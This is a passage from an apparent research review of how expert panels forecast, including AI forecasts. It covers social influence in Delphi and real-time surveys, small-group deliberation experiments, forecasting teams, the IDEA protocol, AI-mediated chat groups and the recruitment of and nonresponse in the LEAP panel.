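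The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gürçay and colleagues mainly compared the errors of individual students, whereas Lorenz and colleagues emphasised the error of the group. The error identity implies that if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. Becker makes this point about the Zurich data, and when Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed those data with their own measure, they also found that social influence had improved accuracy. Seeing the others' answers may therefore help each student but do little for an organiser who wants only the pooled answer.

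*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested whether the pooled answer can improve as well. The experimenters recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered privately, then revised twice, with one minute for each answer. In thirteen decentralised groups, everyone saw the average answer of four other members. In each of thirteen centralised groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one person at the centre, picked at random. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

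In the decentralised groups, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by about 10%, and it fell in twelve of the thirteen groups. The control groups' means did not improve significantly, so second and third attempts at the question cannot explain the gain. The gain in the mean's accuracy was much smaller than the increase in agreement, as it was among Dalkey's students.

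The centralised groups converged almost as much, with a 42% fall in spread, but on average their means did not become reliably more accurate. The error of the mean, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing a central person with a good record would not have helped much on these tasks, because accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another.

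A real-time panel that shows its first answers immediately may behave more like a centralised group than a decentralised one. Although everyone sees the same running mean, one early expert supplied nearly half of the result in the order example. An organiser's example figure is worse, because it is just as central but isn't based on any knowledge.

### When moving towards the group helps

Becker and colleagues analysed their results with a simple model in which a person's new answer is a weighted average:

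new answer = α × own answer + (1 − α) × average of the answers shown

Here α is the weight that people give to their own answer. If everyone has the same α and sees the average of the whole group's private answers, the answers move closer together but their mean doesn't change. The mean changes only if some people give their own answer less weight than others do.

Suppose the test in the five-expert example turns out to take 80 months, so the mean of the private answers, 60, is 20 months too low. All five experts are then shown that mean. If only the two least accurate experts, at 20 and 40, move halfway towards it, the new mean is 66 and the error falls to 14. If only the experts at 80 and 100 move halfway, the new mean is 54 and the error grows to 26. The spread shrinks by the same amount either way, so an organiser who looks only at the spread could not tell whether the mean had become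 more or less accurate.

In the experiments, less accurate people usually revised their estimates more. The correlation between a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41 in Becker's data. This was partly because inaccurate people tended to start further from the figure they were shown and had more room to move, but a correlation of 0.25 remained after Becker allowed for that. The decentralised groups' means improved most on the questions where this tendency was strongest. Gürçay and colleagues found that the least accurate member of a group changed more than the others on all sixteen questions, while the most accurate member changed less on twelve.

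These participants also gave others' answers less weight than the order example assumes. In Becker and colleagues' study, over 80% of revised answers lay between the person's previous answer and the average they were shown. Among these answers, people gave others about 37% of the weight in the first revision and 26% in the second. At 37%, the order example would end at about 48 or 72 months instead of 43 or 77. That is still a large difference, since the panel members hold the same private views in both cases.

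People need some sense of how much they know to judge when to defer to others. Someone estimating the calories in a meal may realise that they are guessing. An AI researcher forecasting a milestone ten years away has probably never learned whether earlier forecasts of that kind were right, and so is less likely to know when to defer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that group accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly, not just that they found it difficult. Most of the learning came from participants who admitted that they were undecided. If the experts who are wrong about AI are also the most certain, feedback may lead better-informed colleagues to adopt their view.

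Showing experts the reasons behind a number can help, because they can then check the argument instead of just following or ignoring the number. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. Their own study can't isolate the effect of reasons, because every chat group also saw the numbers.

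The effect of social influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralisation was only part of the explanation. Decentralised influence worked better when first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, while centralised influence worked better when a few estimates were far higher than the rest. Those few estimates dominate an equally weighted mean, but a central person picked at random is unlikely to hold one of them. Forecasts of AI dates can have this lopsided shape when some experts name years many decades away. Taking the median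 keeps those distant dates from dominating without giving one expert control of the panel.

Showing people more opinions does not necessarily make their revisions better. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), the number of other people's opinions that participants saw affected how often they changed their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved.

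### Trials inside real Delphi panels

Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, tested whether seeing their own earlier ratings influences experts' later ones. In a real Delphi study, they randomly assigned experts to receive feedback with or without their own first ratings. Experts who did not see their earlier ratings changed their opinions more often, and the results suggested they also moved further towards the group. Agreement rose by about the same amount in both conditions.

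One explanation is that seeing an earlier answer anchors an expert to it. Another is that some experts who weren't shown their earlier answer forgot it and gave a slightly different rating, which would count as a change of opinion. Forgetting could also explain why the extra changes didn't increase agreement. The trial measured changes and agreement but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether organisers should display an expert's old answer. Hiding it may make it easier for people to abandon a bad first guess, or it may make well-informed people easier to sway.

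Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) compared real-time panels with ordinary rounds to look for an "initial condition effect", a difference caused by the answers already present when an expert joins. They found no significant differences between the results of the two formats. But the surveys they compared had different participants and took place at different times, so an effect of the format would be hard to detect.

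In a better-controlled comparison, *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to a real-time or a three-round Delphi about a brain condition in newborn babies. Participants rated how important it was for clinical trials to measure each of 92 outcomes, and the two groups prioritised 26 of the outcomes differently. Most people in the real-time survey kept their first ratings, but among those who changed, people who joined later tended to finish closer to the group's final average. This fits the idea that people are pulled more strongly when they are shown more ratings, but it does not prove it, because the researchers did not randomise when people joined, and early and late arrivals may have differed in other ways. Ratings of importance also have no true answer,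 so the trial could not show which format was more accurate.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to record each expert's private answer before showing any group figure. In Quirke and colleagues' real-time survey, the page refreshed to show how others had rated an outcome only after participants had rated it themselves. This adds perhaps a minute per question for experts who want to revise, and no time for the rest. It doesn't stop later convergence, which occurred in all three of the estimation experiments even though everyone had answered privately first. But it preserves the original answers, so the organiser can publish them beside the final ones to show how far the panel moved. None of those experiments compared answering privately first with seeing the group's answers from the start, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

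Private answers may not be completely independent either. In the Zurich experiment, students' first estimates seemed to vary less when they knew that others would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have avoided extreme answers for fear of embarrassment. An organiser could reduce this effect by promising not to show individual answers.

Delaying the display, as Durvey allows, prevents the first few answers from dominating. If the five experts see nothing until three have answered, the low-first order ends at 50.5 months instead of 43. If all five answer before anyone sees the mean, the order doesn't matter, and the average stays at 60 even if they all then move halfway towards it. But a panel of thirty that receives five answers a day would need three days to collect fifteen, and the early experts would have to come back if they wanted to revise. Quirke and colleagues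 used a version of this safeguard. They collected ratings from 17 people before opening the survey to others, then invited those 17 to return, but they did not test different delays. Their real-time survey took 14 weeks and 83% of its participants completed it, compared with 20 weeks and 54% for the three-round survey. Waiting for full rounds can therefore lead to fewer completed responses as well as a longer survey.

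The format of the display seems to matter less than its timing. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar gains in accuracy whether people saw everyone's estimates or only an average. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (2018) found no evidence that the feedback strategy affected how much opinions varied, although participants agreed so closely in the first round that the strategies had little room to differ.

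An organiser can also show experts each other's reasons first, let them revise their answers, and only then show the group figure. This separates changes due to an argument from changes due to the number, but it takes experts more time than the other safeguards. Reading thirty short reasons at half a minute each takes fifteen minutes per question, or two and a half hours for ten questions. Best's experiment supports giving reasons along with statistics, but it did not test whether reasons should come first.

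An empty answer box avoids the pull of a starting value when the format allows one. When experts have to see some number, such as the initial position of a slider, the organiser can randomise it across experts so that the pulls roughly cancel out. Suppose half of a large panel starts at 20 months and the other half at 100, and both halves have private estimates averaging 60. If everyone moves halfway towards their starting value, the two halves average 40 and 80, and the combined average is still 60. Dividing the 40-month gap between the halves by the 80-month gap between the starting values also shows that the starting value received half the weight. Randomising takes almost no extra time, but with a small panel the organiser can't separate the pull from ordinary differences between experts, and high and low values may not pull equally hard. There does not appear to be a published trial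 of the method in an expert panel.

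## Does fast live discussion make forecasts more accurate?

Short discussions have made people's estimates more accurate in several experiments, but mostly on general-knowledge questions. The best evidence on real forecasts comes from teams that had weeks or months to work on each question. In a live discussion, experts can challenge the reasons behind an estimate, but they can also persuade one another to make the same mistake.

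### One minute of talk in groups of five

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people in the audience of a live event. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave everyone 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

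The main comparison used the 280 groups (1,400 people) in which every member gave valid answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Having a second try can't explain this improvement, because on the questions that groups did not discuss, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

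A single group's agreed answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and the same was true of two groups compared with ten people. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups, so the result is less encouraging for an organiser with only one small panel.

This seems to be because discussion reduced the bias that people shared at the start but also pushed groups further apart, as each settled on its own line of argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the average of a group's five first answers tends to be 10 metres too low, with a standard deviation of 6 metres between groups. After discussion, the groups' agreed answers tend to be only 5 metres too low, but their standard deviation is 11 metres. When the answers of several groups are averaged, the typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance divided by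 the number of groups.

| Groups averaged | Typical error of first answers | Typical error of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 m | 12.1 m |
| 4 | 10.4 m | 7.4 m |
| 280 | 10.0 m | 5.0 m |

The larger variation in one group's agreed answer cancels out the benefit of its smaller bias. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups removes much of that variation, and the result is more accurate than even the first answers of all 280 groups.

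An organiser with thirty experts may therefore do better with six separate discussions than with one large one. Navajas and colleagues also found that, for the same number of second private answers, the error was 26% lower on average when each answer came from a different group than when they came from the same groups. The benefit may be smaller for AI experts, since six groups who have read the same papers can separately reach the same wrong conclusion.

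Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, found the result compelling but noted that one minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and wanted another research team to replicate it. A later team that included two of the original researchers allowed five minutes for each question. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) put 500 people into 125 online chatrooms of four. This time the agreed answers had about 39% less error than the average of the same group's first answers, so even single groups benefited.

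The extra four minutes may have helped, but the two experiments also differed in group size and in whether participants spoke or typed. Both used general-knowledge questions, but Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite several replications in other settings, including one in which small groups of untrained citizens deliberated and predicted future events better than individuals did.

### What the more accurate groups talked about

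A group can combine its members' initial estimates or work out a new one. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues illustrate the difference with four people who guess that the Eiffel Tower, which is 324 metres tall, has a height of 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. The group could drop the highest and lowest guesses and average the other two, which gives 350 metres. Or they could reason that the tower is about as tall as a building with 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which also gives 350 metres.

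The researchers had ten people read the chats and rate how much each group had used each approach. Groups that broke the problem into parts had somewhat smaller errors (a correlation of −0.20), and groups that mostly combined their first guesses had somewhat larger ones (0.16). The groups that broke the problem down had not started with better guesses.

To test whether the approach caused the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups to watch a short video recommending one approach or the other. Groups told to break the problem down had errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller (p = 0.04, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the approaches were equally good). In a third experiment, people who used the method in a group improved more than people who used it alone.

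This is useful to an organiser because telling a panel how to discuss a question takes almost no time. However, the effect was modest, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that it may not extend to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Many forecasting questions about AI are like this, such as whether a government will pass a certain law by 2028.

### Forecasting teams with months to work

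The Good Judgment Project, a university team, ran the largest test of how discussion affects real forecasts. It was competing in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's experiments. Participants gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could change their forecasts until a question closed.

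In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 people who communicated through a website. People who saw others' forecasts were more accurate than those who worked alone without them, and team members were more accurate still. The website did not systematically display team members' forecasts, so the teams' advantage probably came more from sharing news articles and arguments than from seeing each other's forecasts. In the second year, teams of up to 15 again did better than people working alone.

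The size of the benefit depended on when people made their forecasts. The scores below cover questions that stayed open at least a month and are averaged across groups that received different kinds of training. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 on the version that runs from 0 to 1.

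| When people made the forecast | Alone | In a team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first week | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, last week | 0.30 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Year 2, first week | 0.44 | 0.39 | 11% |
| Year 2, last week | 0.25 | 0.16 | 36% |

A rapid panel is more like the first week than the last, which suggests a gain of around 10%. The gain from a one-hour meeting may be smaller, because teams had up to seven days to find information and respond to one another.

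Discussion may not explain all of the improvement either, because team members also received training in explaining forecasts, criticising them constructively and working well together. The scores are averages for individuals, so the pooled forecasts may not have improved by the same percentages.

Teams were also vulnerable to surprises. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores. A single question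 can't show that teams were less accurate in general, but it does show that a well-run discussion can leave people more confident in a reasonable forecast that turns out wrong.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a way to get the benefits of discussion without requiring experts to agree. Experts first study the question and make private estimates. They then discuss these estimates as a group and each make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates.

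At both private stages of the protocol, experts give their best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Asking for both ends of the range is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider how their best guess could be too high or too low.

Organisers need the confidence figure to compare experts' ranges. Suppose two experts both give a best guess of 30% and a range of 20% to 50%, but one is 90% confident in the range and the other only 60%. The organiser can convert the second expert's range to 90% confidence by multiplying its distances from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 15% to 60%. This conversion is approximate, but without it the two experts would look equally certain.

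In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, used the protocol to estimate how much AI systems could increase the damage from cyberattacks. They first broke the damage down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attempt. They then split the chance of success into a chance for each step of an attack.

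For each part, experts consider an imaginary AI system whose ability is defined by the hardest task it can reliably solve on a standard test. They might estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They answer for about five levels of ability, so the organisers can plot risk against test results. Experienced forecasters join the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning.

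Murray and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the risk also has drawbacks. A detailed list of steps will leave out some ways an attack could succeed, whereas an expert judging the whole attack might allow for them. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that multiplying their answers gives the risk of an attack that nobody had in mind.

The second private estimate matters because an agreed figure can hide remaining disagreement. A junior expert may accept a senior colleague's number to end a meeting, then enter a different one privately. Murray and colleagues preserve these differences in the final result. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then run many simulations, each using the answers of one randomly chosen expert. If half the experts expect little damage and half expect a lot, the result will show both possibilities.

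Navajas and colleagues' experiment supports this choice. Averages of people's second answers, which they wrote down alone, were more accurate overall than averages of the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. The second answers within each group were still more alike than the first.

SaferAI's version isn't especially fast. A model with 20 parts, each with five levels of ability and four numbers to give in two rounds, would require 800 numbers from every expert. Murray and colleagues therefore let experts answer in their own time, and report that one model can take up to a month of part-time work. (They also tried having AI models play the part of the experts.)

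There is little evidence yet on whether the estimates are accurate, because few data exist on the harm AI has caused. In one small check, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them and the reasons for them with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is a good sign that specialists won't accept just any number they are given, but the check involved one person and provides little evidence on whether specialists would notice smaller errors.

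### Chat groups linked by AI agents

Live discussion becomes difficult when a panel has more than a handful of members, because only one person can speak at a time. Unanimous AI, an American company, tries to solve this with Thinkscape, an online platform that divides a large panel into chat groups of four or five people. Each group has an AI agent that picks out the main arguments and sends them to the agents in other groups. Those agents present the arguments in their own chats as if they were participants. The software chooses arguments that a group hasn't heard yet and that challenge its current view.

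In the company's forecasting studies, an AI language model estimated from participants' messages which outcome each person favoured and how strongly, then averaged these estimates instead of taking a final vote. Someone who argued forcefully could count for more than someone who was right but hesitant. In the more recent study, participants could watch a graph of the group's current view, which might have pulled them towards it. To reduce this effect, the platform shows participants only their own small group's view at first, then gradually widens what they see.

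*Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the platform on 59 baseball games. Groups of 20 to 25 fans had five minutes to discuss who would win each game and by how much. The researchers called a forecast "high confidence" if the group expected a margin of at least 1.5 runs. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 25 to 30 fans on 56 basketball games, again with five minutes for each game. The fans predicted which team would do better than the bookmakers' "spread", a handicap that gives each side a roughly even chance. The researchers left out six games for which the group had no clear preference.

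| Forecasts | Number | Correct | Expected from betting odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, high confidence | 27 | 78% | 57% | 0.020 |
| Baseball, low confidence | 32 | 41% | 53% | not given |
| Basketball, all with a clear preference | 50 | 62% | 50% | 0.059 |
| Basketball, without the 12 quietest discussions | 38 | 68% | 50% | 0.017 |

The baseball result looks much weaker when the high- and low-confidence forecasts are combined. The groups picked the winner in about 34 of the 59 games, or 58%, while the betting odds implied about 55%, a difference of one or two games. The discussions may have separated good forecasts from bad ones, but the researchers would need to show the same pattern in new games. In the basketball study, they again asked groups to choose between high and low confidence, but they reported accuracy by how much the groups talked instead of by confidence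 level.

The 68% figure for basketball depends on leaving out the twelve forecasts with the least conversation, a quarter of the total, of which only five were correct. The researchers do not say they chose this cut-off in advance. In the baseball study they measured messages per minute and divided the games at the average, but in the basketball study they measured characters per minute and removed the bottom quarter. When there are several reasonable ways to measure conversation and divide the games, at least one may give a good result by luck. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of words in a chat and the group's error.

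Without that exclusion, the basketball groups were right 31 times out of 50. Rosenberg and colleagues say that professional gamblers sustain an accuracy of about 55% at most. A group with that true accuracy would do at least as well as the basketball groups about one time in five. The reported p-value of 0.059 also comes from a one-sided test, which considers only unusually good results. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

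Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the groups with Polymarket, an online market where people bet on events. They report that the market's picks were correct 54.8% of the time, against 68.4% for the groups (p = 0.062). But the groups' figure comes from the 38 games with more conversation, and the market's supposedly comes from all 50. No whole number of correct picks out of 50 or 38 gives 54.8%, so it is unclear which games the market's figure covers.

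The best test of whether discussion helped would compare the groups' picks with the same people's private picks. Participants made private picks before each basketball discussion, and the 43 who took part most often were right 52% of the time on average. The groups did better than 36 of them. But a group can beat most of its members by pooling their picks without discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how often the majority of the private picks was correct, so we can't tell from their results whether discussion improved accuracy beyond pooling.

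Both studies have four authors, three of whom work for Unanimous AI, which has an interest in a good result. Even if independent researchers confirmed the results, those results would be weak evidence that fast live discussion improves judgments about AI policy. Sports fans have detailed statistics on thousands of similar games and learn the result within a day, as with the horse races Gordon described. Experts judging a new AI licensing law may have no comparable law to learn from.

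### Writing together in silence

Forecasters have also tried less technical ways to let several people contribute at once. In one community, 4 to 12 forecasters met on a call most Sundays for eight months and wrote silently in a shared online document. In one session, they estimated the chance of a two-year period in which the computing power used for AI would not double.

A facilitator kept time and led the group through fixed steps. The forecasters first agreed on what the words in the question meant, and then everyone made a forecast alone. After discussing these forecasts, they looked at how often similar things had happened before, considered the details of the present case, imagined different scenarios and wrote down what would change their minds. They could also look things up. At the end, everyone made a new forecast and compared it with their first.

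In the document, people could work on different points at the same time and add a short tag to support a comment or ask for more information. The organisers designed the format for good forecasters who knew little about AI, so it emphasised understanding the question more than a Delphi panel usually does. Specialists might need less of this, though they may still disagree about what a question means.

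The organisers felt that 10 to 30 minutes of joint work gave them a much better understanding of a question. They were less sure that the sessions avoided groupthink, because participants could see who had written what. The format seems a promising way to run a discussion, but the organisers did not publish accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their work whether it improves forecasts. Participants forecast privately before and after the discussion, so an organiser could use questions that resolve soon to check whether the later forecasts are more accurate.

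### Does taking more time help?

People who spend longer on their forecasts tend to be more accurate. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both years of the IARPA tournament. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with the time people spent viewing a question before forecasting, which accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of forecasts people made per question, a measure of how often they updated, which accounted for about 24% of the variation.

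The times seem to have been short. The paper gives the average as 3.60 minutes, but its table labels the same figure as seconds. The figure may instead be a logarithm, in which case the typical time could be well under a minute. The website also could not record research that people did elsewhere, such as reading the news.

These correlations don't show that giving people more time would make them more accurate, because the researchers didn't assign different deadlines. Careful or motivated people may both take longer and forecast better. People who took longer on an unrelated pattern-recognition test also tended to be slightly better forecasters. Team members spent more time on questions too, and had other advantages. After the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training, teamwork and other factors, the correlation between time and accuracy fell to 0.13 on a comparable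 scale.

People who updated their forecasts often did better because they took account of new information, which a one-off panel can't do. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's. Another hour in a meeting gives experts no new events to learn from, but asking them again next month might. Because important AI results can appear within weeks, several short panels could be more useful than one long one.

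A little preparation may also improve accuracy. In the tournament's first year, about 45 minutes of training taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Among people working alone, those with training scored 0.40 in the first week and those without it scored 0.44, an improvement about as large as the benefit of working in a team. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, this is stronger evidence than the correlations with time. In the second year, though, training made a significant difference only to forecasts made in the middle of the period when a question was open.

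None of these studies compares the same panel under short and long deadlines. At RAND, Dalkey did vary the time allowed and found that his students did best with about 30 seconds, but they could not look anything up. The discussion experiments used one minute, 90 seconds or five minutes per question, with different people and different questions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of speed.

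An organiser could test the effect of speed directly by dividing a panel in two. One half would answer the odd-numbered questions in ten minutes and the even-numbered ones after a week of research, and the other half would do the opposite. Every question would then have both quick and slow forecasts, and every expert would have worked under both deadlines. To keep the test fair, the organiser would have to stop the halves from sharing their answers and choose questions that a week's news was unlikely to affect much.

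Such a test would need many questions. Suppose the extra week improves the Brier score by 0.02 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, and the gap between the quick and slow scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. The organiser would need about 200 independent resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Getting that many on AI probably means asking about the next few months. The results may understate how much research helps with a question about 2035, where experts have more to think through, or overstate it if nobody can find useful evidence that far ahead.

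## How much does it matter who is on the panel?

Researchers have compared the AI forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists, and found little difference between the groups. Forecasts vary much more within each profession than between professions. An organiser may therefore need to worry less about the mix of professions on a panel. However, the groups' forecasts may be similar because they rely on the same evidence, in which case they could all be wrong in the same way.

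### How LEAP recruited its experts

Most of this evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three waves. About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions and explain their answers. For example, they forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the organisers offer prizes for accuracy.

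In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they chose people mainly by reputation. They invited the most cited AI researchers and lead authors of highly rated papers at two major conferences. They found economists through citations, an existing panel of prominent economists and conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, they looked for people credited on leading AI models and technical staff at well-funded companies. They picked policy researchers at random from think tanks. They also asked each invitee to recommend others, including two the invitee expected to agree with and two the invitee expected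 to disagree with.

| Group | People on the organisers' lists | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

About 7% of the people on these lists took part. The remaining 59 panellists probably came from other sources, such as recommendations. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The organisers had no category for people who mainly know how AI works out in practice, such as hospital managers or teachers.

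### Do different kinds of expert give different forecasts?

Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

If the groups held identical views, about 20 comparisons would reach significance by chance at the 5% threshold. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would do so only about one time in a hundred. But they are not independent, because the same people appear in many of them, and someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too. The extra dozen are therefore weak evidence that the groups differ.

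Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons could also have missed real differences because the groups are small. On the question about work hours, the experts' median forecast was 18%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 9% to 30%. If economists in general would say 16% and industry employees 20%, a comparison with about 60 people in each group would miss that difference roughly seven times in ten.

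Superforecasters gave significantly different forecasts from the experts about 30% of the time, and they usually expected less progress. The median superforecaster thought that driverless cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%. The public also tended to expect less progress than the experts. Whether a panel is made up of experts therefore seems to affect its forecast more than which kind of expert is on it.

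One explanation for the similarity between the expert groups is that their professions matter little. If so, an organiser in a hurry could fill a panel with whichever of these specialists were available. The choice of individuals would still matter on a small panel. The median of ten experts picked at random from LEAP would typically be about six percentage points away from the full panel's 18% on the work-hours question.

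The other explanation is that the groups share sources, and therefore errors. LEAP's organisers give everyone the same background information. For the work-hours question, they told panellists that generative AI was assisting about 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 2% was too low, it could have lowered the forecasts of both economists and computer scientists.

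The experts don't all reason alike, though. Across the questions that let experts give a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. It seems more likely that experts read much of the same evidence but interpret it differently, and that each profession has a similar mix of optimists and sceptics.

Once enough questions resolve, LEAP's organisers can test whether the groups share errors. If the four groups' medians for work hours were 16%, 17%, 19% and 20%, and the true figure turned out to be 35%, all four would have made nearly the same mistake. One such result could be bad luck, so the organisers would need to see the pattern on several unrelated questions.

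### Does the panel's expertise fit the question?

LEAP compared only people who work on AI or its effects, so its results don't show that experts in other fields would do equally well. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected AI and its governance to look like in 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, July 2026).

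Respondents split almost evenly on who would be able to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to keep that ability, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Few took a position in between, so most seem to have had a definite view.

The Council suggests that the split reflects two views of how AI will develop. Some experts expect better systems to keep needing more data and computing power, which would make them too expensive for most countries. Others expect new methods or chips to make frontier AI much cheaper. Choosing between these views takes knowledge of AI research, chip manufacturing and the cost of training large models, and knowing about foreign policy doesn't help much.

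Foreign-policy experts are better placed to answer other questions in the survey. For example, respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules on AI. More than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Judging that requires knowing something about how governments react to disasters, but also about how likely a serious accident is.

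An organiser could divide such questions between panels. For example, AI researchers and chip specialists might see a 40% chance that frontier AI becomes cheap by 2035. Foreign-policy experts might then put the chance that dozens of states would build it at 80% if it is cheap and 10% if it is not. The combined forecast would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. Each panel answers only the part it knows about, and readers can see which part they disagree with. But this takes longer than a single survey, and both panels need the same definition of "cheap".

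### Experts who don't reply

Suppose an organiser asks 1,000 experts whether they expect a certain AI law to pass. Only 150 reply, and 90 of them, or 60%, say yes. The share of all 1,000 who expect the law to pass could be as low as 9%, if none of the other 850 expect it to, or as high as 94%, if all of them do.

In general, if a share r of the experts reply and a share p of those say yes, then:

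rp ≤ true share saying yes ≤ rp + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of experts who did not reply. At LEAP's response rate of about 7%, the gap would be about 93 percentage points. When fewer than half of the experts reply, the median of everyone invited could be anywhere on the scale.

Organisers narrow these worst-case limits by making an assumption about the people who didn't reply. They usually assume that non-repliers would have answered like repliers, which makes the estimate 60%. A weaker assumption is that the share saying yes among non-repliers is within 20 percentage points of the share among repliers, which puts the true share between 43% and 77%. The replies can't show whether either assumption is correct.

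Murphy and colleagues assumed that the experts who replied were representative of those invited, after adjusting for known differences between the two groups. They gave more weight to underrepresented experts, such as employees of the top labs, and less to overrepresented ones, such as people with ties to effective altruism. They also adjusted for age, gender, experience, education, continent and field. These adjustments typically left the experts' median forecasts unchanged, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations.

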